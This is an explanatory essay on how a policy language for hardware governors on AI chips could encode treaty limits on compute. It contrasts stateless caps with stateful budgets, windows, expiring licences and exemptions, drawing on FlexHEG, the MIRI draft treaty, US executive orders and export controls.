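# Stateless caps and stateful cumulative rules in policy languages for AI chips

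## What a policy language for AI chips is and who has to trust it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Data centres link thousands of these chips together. Their work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and their speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report.

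Self-reported figures may be good enough between a regulator and the companies in its jurisdiction. They are hardly good enough between two rival states that have agreed to limit AI computing, each with good reason to suspect the other of cheating. Inspectors with full access to the data centres could check the figures, but they would also see commercial and military secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers could find a third party they would all trust with that much access. They instead propose a design called FlexHEG, which puts a small trusted component, the guarantee processor, next to every AI chip. "Governor" is a more general name for any component, in or beside an AI chip, that reads a policy, checks the chip's use and can stop it.

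The policy is a signed, machine-readable set of rules. The policy language is the notation in which the two states write it. Every expression has a fixed meaning, so engineers on both sides can work out from the text alone what a chip will do. If the notation has an expression for "now" but none for "so far this year", the states cannot write an annual limit. Adding the second expression means adding a counter, a place to store it and code to update it, all of which both states must then inspect. The main question in designing or judging a policy language is how much it should be able to express, given how much more the states would have to inspect.

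### What the governor reads and what it can do

In the FlexHEG design, the governor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and sits between the chip and the outside world. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider making it a block on the main chip, a separate small die nearby, a plug-in card, or a replacement for the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. They find the replacement network card promising for existing chips because a third party might be able to make it.

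A meter, the circuit or code that measures use, can draw on several kinds of reading. The crudest is a count of clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip's circuits step forward, which shows how long the chip ran but not what it ran. Performance counters give more detail because they count events inside the chip. Ansari, drawing on work by the RAND research institute, notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power. These would make the cheapest meter but, in Ansari's judgement, also the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can reach them and Nvidia meant them for debugging.

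Each chip in a large training run appears to do only ordinary matrix multiplications, and only the network traffic between chips shows what they are computing together. Power draw is hard to fake without physically changing the equipment, but Ansari observes that one cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power draw alone. Petrie and Aarne also list the contents of the chip's memory and the instructions it receives, though the instructions are evidence only if one trusts the chip to carry them out. They suggest comparing several independent readings, so that a cheat would have to falsify all of them at once.

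Depending on its readings, the governor can let the work continue, halt the chip or slow it down. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU (the most common kind of AI chip) drops to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. A licence is a signed message that gives one chip an allowance of use. The governor can also sign a statement, for instance that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, which the owner can show to the other state without disclosing the exact figure.

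### One decision, from reading to verdict

Suppose that the policy contains a single rule: a chip may send no more than 1 gigabyte per second to chips outside its approved group. (The figure has a history. Ansari traces a limit of about this size to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls.)

The policy reaches the governor as a short file, and the governor first checks the signatures on it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim version of the FlexHEG proposal, would have the governor accept new firmware only if an agreed number, *k*, of *n* authorised parties had signed it. The same test would work for a policy, and with two states *k* and *n* would both be 2. If a signature is missing, the old policy stays in force. If both are valid, the governor turns the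 rule into a comparison, *r* ≤ 1 GB/s, where *r* is the current reading of the network meter.

When the meter reads *r* = 0.7, the comparison holds and the governor lets the traffic pass. When it later reads *r* = 1.3, the comparison fails and the governor holds traffic back until the rate drops. The governor doesn't use earlier readings or verdicts, so it could lose them all in a power cut and still decide the next case correctly, as long as it has the policy and a working meter.

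A rule of this kind is stateless because its verdict depends only on present readings and fixed constants. A road speed limit is also stateless, since a police officer with a radar gun needs only the car's speed and the number on the sign, not a record of how the driver behaved that morning. A rule is stateful if its verdict depends on something recorded earlier, as with a monthly data allowance on a mobile phone. To decide whether the next megabyte is within the allowance, the phone company needs a running total and the date on which the month began. If it loses the total, it must either give the customer free data or cut off somebody who has paid.

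The difference is easy to put in symbols. Write *x* for the present readings, *c* for the constants in the policy and *v* for the verdict. A stateless rule is one function:

*v* = *f*(*x*, *c*)

A stateful rule has a stored record *s* as well, and a second function to bring the record up to date after each reading:

*v* = *f*(*x*, *c*, *s*)
*s*(next) = *g*(*x*, *c*, *s*)

So the designer has to supply the update function *g* and somewhere to keep *s*. That storage must survive a power cut and resist rollback, in which the chip's owner restores an earlier copy of *s*, erasing use the governor had already counted. A faulty reading affects only one verdict under the bandwidth rule, but it stays in a running total and can affect every later verdict.

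Treaty limits on computing come in five main forms:

- A cap limits a quantity at the present moment, such as bandwidth or the number of connected chips.
- A cumulative budget limits a total since a fixed starting point, with no refill.
- A rolling-window limit restricts the total within any period of a given length, say any 30 days, wherever the period starts.
- An expiring permission lapses at a set time or after a set amount of use.
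- An exemption is a condition under which a rule does not apply, or under which work does not count toward a limit.

The cap is stateless by definition. The other four generally require some stored information, though the amount varies widely. Any ambitious agreement would probably include a clause of each kind.

### Why rival states want little to inspect

The trusted code base, which security writers usually call the "trusted computing base", is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the verdict to be right. For the bandwidth rule, it includes the network meter, the signature check, the program that interprets the policy, and the circuit that holds back traffic. A rule that mentions dates adds a clock, and a stateful rule adds protected storage. Petrie and Aarne would like to keep the AI chip out of this base, so they place the governor on the data path, where it can treat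 the chip as a black box. A policy that relies on the chip's own FLOP counter adds part of the chip to the base.

Each state has to check this equipment for itself, including for spying, because it can't rely on its rival's word or, in most cases, the manufacturer's. A governor sees everything that enters and leaves the chip, so a hidden channel out of the governor would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues rules out any "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review, and they think the chips could run in a data centre with no outside connection.

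Each side might also worry that the other, while helping to design the governor, left a flaw in it for its own engineers to use later. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the whole design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting three governors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle any disagreement by majority vote.

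The hardest worry to answer is that a state could use the governor to switch off a rival's chips. No state will fill its data centres with chips that are open to this. Petrie and colleagues address part of the problem by separating the tamper response, which may destroy the chip, from the governor, so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely. But they also suggest that the governor might block the chip unless it installs a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. If every update needs both states' signatures, either state can stop the other's chips by declining to sign. The 2024 proposal would let every chip return at any time to a permanently approved minimal policy, perhaps nothing more than a maximum cluster size. That would remove most of the threat, but it would also let either state fall back to the weakest set of rules whenever it liked. Ansari regards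 the main objection to remote disablement as political, and better engineering alone seems unlikely to resolve it.

In each of these cases the inspecting state is trying to establish that no part of the governor does anything it should not. Every additional circuit or line of code gives inspectors more to check, and it can interact with parts they have already cleared. Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated governor is much easier to inspect than the accelerator, because it can be smaller and simpler, and its makers can publish it without giving away trade secrets. A separate design by James Petrie, for off-switches embedded in the chip, uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each on a chip that has 80 billion, according to Ansari's summary. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once the designer adds defences against glitching and side-channel attacks. Designers disagree about whether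 a governor should be a bare circuit of this sort or a programmable processor.

### How much of this exists

FlexHEG is a design proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules. Ansari's survey gives the clearest picture of what is missing. It places 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Requires R&D" means technically plausible but without a working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear path to building the thing. The ratings that matter most for a policy language are these:

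| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Software checks of a chip's location | Near-term |
| FLOP metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from a FlexHEG governor | Requires R&D |
| Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Bandwidth limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Cryptographic approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative |

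The bandwidth limit is in the lowest tier even though it is the easiest of these rules to write. Ansari gives two reasons, neither related to memory: no chip with such a limit exists, and nobody has published an analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training while sparing legitimate scientific computing. For on-chip mechanisms in general, Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years.

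Some hardware exists. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that relied on high-resolution power measurements. Neither is the tested, tamper-resistant meter that a higher rating on Ansari's scale would require.

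Government action up to December 2026 has concerned where chips are, and hardly at all how much they compute. The Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The requirement is loose, since the committee text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and periodic audits are among the options. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence package,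 which Congress had yet to pass.

Nvidia has moved in the same direction. On 30 November it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid 2026) describes the tool as an open-source program on the server that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and adds that on the two newest chip generations it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. Unlike a governor, the tool has read-only access, so it cannot refuse work, and everything it collects goes to one American company. A rival state would presumably object to both features.

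In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed an approach that needs no policy on the chip. During a ten-year pause, manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models and are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the researchers explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Building the limit into the circuits may leave less to trust on each chip, but the states could not revise the limit on chips already made.

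None of the proposals, bills and products described here comes with a published policy language for treaty limits on chips, though one may exist elsewhere. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the nearest thing, the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the security company OPAQUE released in 2026. A developer signs a set of conditions, and a customer's hardware must prove that it meets them before it receives the key to decrypt a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The manifest is a signed, machine-readable policy that produces a verdict, but it governs access to a model and does not limit computing. The standard includes 91 conformance checks, all of which run on synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them therefore shows that the software applies the conditions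 correctly, but not whether the evidence from a real chip is true.

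## Sorting treaty limits by what the chip must remember

A policy language designer starts from limits that lawyers and diplomats have written, or might write, and works out what a chip would need to apply them. A limit is stateless if a governor could lose all its records and still apply the limit correctly. Otherwise, the governor must remember the records it needs to apply the limit.

A limit's unit usually shows whether the chip must remember past use. A governor can read FLOP/s at any moment, but FLOP must be added up over time. Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI training, mentions two typical regulatory figures whose units differ by one letter: 10²⁰ FLOPS, which caps a cluster's speed, and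 10²⁵ FLOP, which limits a total.

The designer also needs to know whether the limit applies to a chip, a cluster, a training run, an owner or a state. A governor can count the work of its own chip, but a training run may spread over thousands of chips. If 10,000 chips share a run of 10²⁵ FLOP equally, each does 10²¹ FLOP, which a modern AI chip at full speed can complete in under two weeks. A single chip's count therefore cannot show that the chip is part of a run of that size.

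### Limits that governments have written

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to each model's total compute, so it has the form of a cumulative budget. Crossing it triggers extra duties rather than a ban, but determining whether a model has crossed it still requires a running total across every chip that worked on the model.

The threshold can change. Ansari notes that Article 51(3) of the Act allows updates without prescribing a formula for them, and cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10²⁶. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the parties to Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would review their threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Neither arrangement requires the chip to store more, because each update replaces one constant in the policy with another.

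US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, had both stateless and cumulative thresholds. Ansari describes a reporting duty for cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking. Both figures describe the cluster's current capacity, so this is a cap with two conditions that requires no memory of past use. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the compute threshold.

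*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions the order's other threshold, which required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like the European threshold, this is a total for each model. A cluster exactly at the first threshold would reach the second after a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed. A much smaller cluster could also reach it given enough time, and nobody could detect this from the cluster's speed alone.

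The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule of January 2025, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 for governments that signed an arrangement with the United States. The rule measured chips in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, gives the quota as 790 million TPP, which equals 49,924 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

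Under the AI Diffusion Rule, each shipment uses up part of a country's quota, so the limit is stateful, but the record belongs in a ledger at the export office and the chips don't need to store anything. BIS, the bureau in charge, had a "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its page about the rule. A governor on a chip could not apply this limit in any policy language, because the chip cannot detect how many others its country has bought. The rule is defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy.

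### Limits in treaty drafts and proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty, article by article, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban post-training, the further training of a model after its main training, above 10²³ FLOP. All three thresholds apply to the total compute used over a training run, and the drafters describe the numbers as best guesses.

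To apply these limits, the meter must account for the chip's number format, because the draft counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Applying them also requires knowing when the model was made, which no meter can measure, because the draft treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. For example, the draft allows a company to train a new model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP if it has approval, but forbids it from using the same amount to continue training a model from 2025. The chips could give identical readings in both cases, so the verdict depends on a record of when the model was made, which has to accompany the model.

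The draft also sets a cap, under which any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together over a network. A chip can check most of these conditions from current readings, though its location is difficult for it to measure.

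Scher and colleagues set the cap at 16 H100s partly by asking how long a cluster that small would need to reach their limits on total computation. They estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. So the cap partly enforces a limit on the total without any counter, as long as nobody is willing to wait two years.

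The same article also bars owners of smaller sets of chips from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. This rule requires memory, because an inspector can detect rotation only by comparing where the chips are now with a record of where they were before. The draft creates a register of chips, which each state must update at least every 90 days, but the register covers only clusters above the 16-chip line.

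The head of the treaty's technical body may change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the member states on the Executive Council approve it. To enforce this expiry, a governor would need a clock, the date of the change and the old threshold. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also favour limited lifetimes for updates to a governor's rules, so that everyone stays up to date.

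The MIRI draft allows exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The memory each exemption needs depends on how the technical body writes it. An unlimited exemption for medical work requires the chip only to recognise such work, while an exemption for the first 10²³ FLOP of it also requires a counter. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. That exemption would be simpler still, because a chip's type never changes.

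Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several limits on the chip itself. Their "tamper-proof FLOP cap" would shut a chip down once its work reached a threshold. Despite its name, this is a cumulative budget and needs a counter, which a designer who went by the name would leave out. Their offline licences could expire after a set amount of work or at a set time. A third mechanism, the fixed set, is a stateless cap on the bandwidth between chips or the number that can communicate during a training run. If the policy lists the chips in the set, that list is a constant, not a record of past events.

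They acknowledge that an owner could evade a limit on each chip by splitting a large training run into many small ones. A budget for each chip and a budget for each run are therefore different limits, although the arithmetic is the same. A chip's budget needs one number stored in one place, while a run's budget must combine counts from every chip in the run and identify which run each piece of work belongs to.

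Limits can also attach to an owner. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that American companies should wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it to automate AI research. This is the reverse of an expiring permission, because the permission begins at a set time. The rule requires a clock and one stored date for each model.

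| Text and limit | Rule form | Reading needed | Memory needed | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative budget | FLOP spent on training | Running total across chips | Model |
| Order 14110: 10²⁰ operations per second with 100 Gbit/s | Cap | Capacity and bandwidth | None | Cluster |
| Order 14110: 10²⁶ operations | Cumulative budget | Operations spent on training | Running total across chips | Model |
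| AI Diffusion Rule: 790 million TPP | Cumulative budget | Rated performance of exported chips | Export ledger, none on the chip | State |
| Scher and colleagues: 10²⁴, 10²³ and 10²² FLOP | Cumulative budget | FLOP and number format | Running total across chips; the model's date of origin | Training run |
| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100s outside declared facilities | Cap | Capacity, memory, bandwidth, location | None, except for the ban on rotation | Cluster |
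| Scher and colleagues: emergency thresholds | Closest to an expiring permission | Date | Date of the change; the old threshold | The rule itself |
| Scher and colleagues: carve-outs | Exemption | Type of work | Depends on the wording | Activity |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: "FLOP cap" | Cumulative budget | FLOP | Running total | Chip |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: offline licence | Expiring permission | FLOP or time | Allowance left, or end date | Chip |
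| Al Ramiah and colleagues: fixed set | Cap | Connected chips or bandwidth | None | Cluster |
| Lifland and colleagues: nine-month delay | Closest to an expiring permission, reversed | Date and type of work | Date the model finished training | Owner |

None of these is clearly a rolling-window limit. Legal drafters seem to prefer a total for a project or a quota for a fixed period, perhaps because people can administer them from ordinary records.

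### Texts too vague to classify

Some of these limits are less settled than the table suggests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports disagreement over what a training threshold should count. Some would count only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Others would add post-training and even inference, running the finished model. If inference counts, the total grows for as long as anyone uses the model, so the record has to last that long too.

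The MIRI draft is more careful than most and defines a training run at some length, but the definition does not settle when one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a company gives an old model ten rounds of post-training, each of 9 × 10²² FLOP. Each round is below the limit of 10²³, but together they total nine times the limit. The company has complied if the rounds count as separate runs, but if they count as one, the governor must keep a running total of training compute for the life of the model. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes, and an annex would have to specify which rounds count as the same run.

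A few words can make the difference between a stateless rule and a stateful one. Article VII of the draft would let the technical body restrict the "number or rate of FLOP/s" at which chips operate. Since FLOP/s is already a rate, the "number" might be a chip's speed, which needs no memory, or the total of its operations, which needs a counter. The article gives a purpose, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, but either reading would fit it. Article VI allows limits on "total annual production" of AI chips. It names no figure, and "annual" could mean a calendar year or any twelve months. (That limit would apply to factories, so at least no governor would have to interpret it.)

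A summary can omit what kind of limit a rule sets, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie describes the quota as covering exports during a given period, but the White House fact sheet mentions 50,000 GPUs per country and no period. Someone reading only the fact sheet might take the quota for a cap on how many chips a country may hold at once, in which case scrapping old chips would make room for new ones.

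Lifland and colleagues propose that companies devote a minimum share of their computing, for example 70%, to inference for outside customers. They outline the proposal without specifying the period over which to measure the share. If the minimum applies at every moment, a company with 100,000 chips must always have at least 70,000 of them serving customers, and checking compliance requires no memory of past use. If it applies over a 30-day month, the company could use every chip for training for nine days and for serving customers for the other 21. An auditor would then need a record of the whole month.

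They also give "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a rule based on outside risk assessments. This rule does specify a period, but a chip cannot measure existential risk, so human assessors have to apply it.

A designer who finds this kind of ambiguity should send it back to the negotiators with a list of the possible rules and the memory each would need. The designer shouldn't settle it alone, because the choice determines how much equipment both states have to inspect.

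### An invented agreement with five clauses

Different people wrote the real texts with different aims, so the rule forms are easier to compare in a single agreement. Suppose that two rival states adopt the following five clauses. They apply to a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to the 989 trillion FLOP/s that Scher and colleagues give for the H100.

| Clause | Wording | Form | Attaches to | Memory needed |
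|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At most 1,000 chips connected in one group. | Cap | Cluster | None |
| B | At most 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip in any 30 days. | Rolling-window limit | Chip | Use over the past 30 days |
| C | At most 10²⁵ FLOP per training run. | Cumulative budget | Training run | Running total across chips |
| D | Permission to operate lapses after 90 days unless renewed. | Expiring permission | Chip | Date of the last renewal |
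| E | Certified weather simulation does not count toward Clause B, up to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per chip in any 30 days. | Exemption | Chip and type of work | Exempt use over the past 30 days |

Clause A would allow a group much larger than the MIRI draft's 16 H100s and much smaller than the executive order's 100,000 or so. Like any limit on connections, it must define "connected", and it could do so using the draft's figure of 25 Gbit/s.

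Clause B allows about half of what the chip could do. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the chip could perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. The owner may spread the allowance evenly, or run the chip at full speed for 15 days and then leave it idle for 15. The word "any" matters because if the clause said "each calendar month" instead, the chip could run at full speed for the last 15 days of one month and the first 15 of the next, doing twice the intended amount in 30 days.

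Clause C uses the European figure but turns it from a trigger for extra duties into a prohibition. Like the MIRI draft, it fails to define when a run ends. Clause D resembles the time-limited licences of the pause-button proposal.

The exemption in Clause E is also a rolling-window limit, so it needs a second record of the same kind as Clause B's. Its allowance equals 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, of full-speed work. A chip that uses up both allowances can do 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, about 58% of its capacity. The governor must also distinguish certified weather simulation from everything else, which it cannot do by counting operations.

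Clause C needs the most awkward memory, but Clauses A and B alone would not stop groups of chips from sharing a run that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. They would nearly be enough for a single group of 1,000 chips, which would take 116 days to reach that total at full speed and about 220 days under Clause B. But ten such groups sharing a run could reach it in 11.6 days without breaking either clause, because each chip would do 10²¹ FLOP, less than Clause B allows.

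The groups would have to communicate over slow links, which was a serious obstacle until recently. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across distant machines achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. If that holds for the largest models, only Clause C would stop such a run from going further, and that clause depends on a total that none of the 10,000 governors can calculate from its own meter.

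## Writing a cap that needs no memory

Clause A, the only stateless clause in the invented agreement, allows at most 1,000 chips connected in one group. It takes one line of policy:

`allow if connected_chips <= 1000`

Here `connected_chips` is the current reading from the network meter, and 1000 is a constant both states have signed. When another chip asks to join the group, the governor adds it to the count, compares the total with 1000, and accepts or refuses the connection.

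A small circuit can compare the two numbers without a processor. It compares them in binary, one digit at a time, starting with the most significant. At the first digit where they differ, the number with a 1 is larger. Suppose the constant is 1,000, or 1111101000 in binary, and the reading is 1,001, or 1111101001. The first nine digits match, but the last is 1 in the reading and 0 in the constant, so the reading is too high and the answer is no.

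The comparison takes about six logic gates per binary digit. Ten digits would be too few, because they only go up to 1,023. If a ten-digit meter rolled over to zero after that, it would show a group of 1,024 chips as zero, and the governor would allow it. Twenty digits go past a million, and comparing them takes about 120 gates, or fewer than 1,000 transistors.

### Checking the circuit

At a million tests per second, inspectors can try all 1,048,576 possible readings in about a second with the constant set at 1,000. Trying every reading against every possible constant would take about 13 days. A running total as large as Clause B's needs 71 binary digits, and trying every value at the same speed would take 75 million years.

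Tests alone would not catch deliberate sabotage, because a circuit with a few hidden storage cells could pass the first trillion tests and then start allowing everything. Inspectors therefore also have to confirm that the circuit contains no storage, using the design and scans of sample chips. This is feasible for 120 gates but much harder for a processor, which contains a lot of storage by design.

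After a power cut, the governor reloads the constant, counts the connected chips again and gets the same result as before. The constant itself needs some protection. If the states lower the limit from 2,000 chips to 1,000, the old policy still has two valid signatures, so an owner could reinstall it. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual defence for firmware, in which the device keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older versions. Clause A would need a few bytes of protected memory to do the same, but these would record amendments to the policy, not use of the chips. A limit built permanently into the circuit would not need this memory.

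An attacker could also target the signature check. Petrie and Aarne warn that a precisely timed voltage glitch can make some devices accept a false signature. The comparison would then run correctly but use the wrong constant.

### Counting the chips in a group

Comparing a count with the cap is easy, but getting the count is hard. The closest published match to Clause A is the "adjustable cap" that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. Each chip may communicate with only a limited number of others, and only a trusted authority can change the limit. One way to enforce the limit is to encrypt all traffic between chips and restrict who receives the keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but its faster links to other chips would probably need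 their own encryption circuits.

A limit on each chip's connections does not by itself limit the size of the group. A chip that may connect to 999 others could connect to 500 in one building and 499 in the next, which joins the two sets. Repeating this would produce a group of any size in which every governor's comparison holds. Network cards and switches have a similar limitation, because they receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. The owner could also rotate connections, linking a chip to one set of 999 in the morning and another in the afternoon.

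The "fixed set", which O'Gara and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, avoids both problems. The manufacturer or installer assembles the chips into a pod, and each chip may communicate at high speed only with others in its pod. The policy no longer needs to count anything:

`allow if other_chip in approved_group`

Groups cannot overlap as long as no chip is on two lists, and rotation fails because the list stays the same. A list of 1,000 identities at 32 bytes each takes up 32 kilobytes.

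The drawback is that some chips regularly fail in large clusters. Each replacement requires a new list, which both states would have to sign in the invented agreement. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to update the list.

They also describe how an attacker could get around both designs by compromising a few devices and using them as a bridge between supposedly separate groups. Data could also leave a chip through its connection to the server's main processor. That route would be slower, but a meter on only the chip-to-chip links would miss it, so the governor's reading has to cover every port.

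### Limiting the bandwidth between pods

A pod needs an outside connection to be usable, so a fixed set also needs a cap on outside bandwidth. The cap has to allow inference while making it impractical for several pods to train a model together.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through an example in which pods of 128 H100s train Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pods usually share training by each processing different data, sending out a proposed correction to every parameter, and receiving the average of all the corrections. At 16 bits per parameter, each pod sends about 810 GB and receives the same amount every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way.

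Inference on text needs far less bandwidth than training, because it only has to transfer the text. A pod that reads 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, at 17 bits each, needs 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training.

The gap shrinks if the cheat's training sends less data between pods. Scher and Thiergart allow for pods that exchange corrections a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They then suggest a cap of 125 kB/s, which is enough for inference but about a hundredth of that reduced requirement. The evidence for these reductions is thin. One experiment matched ordinary training while exchanging corrections only every 500 steps, but its model had only 150 million parameters. The compression result came from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model.

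Another way to cheat is to give each pod a few layers of one enormous model and pass intermediate results from pod to pod. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods under their cap would process 12.5 tokens per second this way. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave the run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

They present the cap as an illustration. Under it, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so they suggest allowing full bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. That exception makes the rule stateful, because the governor has to record when it last opened the link. If the policy instead named fixed times, such as the first ten minutes after midnight on alternate days, the governor would need a trustworthy clock but no record. Images and video may also need more bandwidth than the cap allows.

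Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes restricting each pod's memory and fast storage as well as its outside bandwidth. A pod would have just enough of all three to run models up to a fixed size with reasonable efficiency.

Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits highly feasible within two years, whereas Ansari puts them in the lowest tier of readiness. They are rating different equipment. Ansari means limits built into the chip, while Scher and Thiergart would slow the network between pods and use inspectors and cameras to make sure nobody adds another link. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention low-throughput cables as one option. A slow cable caps bandwidth without a governor, and inspectors can check it by reading the label and testing the speed.

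### Export limits and the chips built to fit them

Export controls already apply caps to chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) classifies these caps as static because they take effect at manufacture. An official compares the chip's specifications with the thresholds before sale, so the chip doesn't need to read a policy.

The US rule of October 2022 restricted chips that had at least 4,800 TPP (the measure of processing performance used in the Diffusion Rule) and at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. Nvidia's A100 had 4,992 TPP and exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but only 400 GB/s. It also made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, with bandwidth reduced from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

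In October 2023 the regulators dropped the bandwidth condition and added thresholds that took account of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had 2,368 TPP, just under a threshold of 2,400. It also had more memory bandwidth than the H100. Memory bandwidth is valuable for inference, and those thresholds did not cover it. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

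Nvidia was following the rules, and manufacturers will respond to any cap in the same way, by getting as close to the constant as they can and improving whatever the rule does not measure. Clause A limits the number of chips but not their speed, so a state could double a group's computing power by replacing every chip with one twice as fast. Negotiators can prevent this by writing the cap in FLOP/s.

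Changing the constant takes time, and buyers can use the delay. The Institute for Progress reports in *The H20 Problem* that plans to control high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the United States enacted the controls in December 2024. The constant can also go up. According to *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, direct exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth have qualified for case-by-case review since January 2026. The H100 is below both figures.

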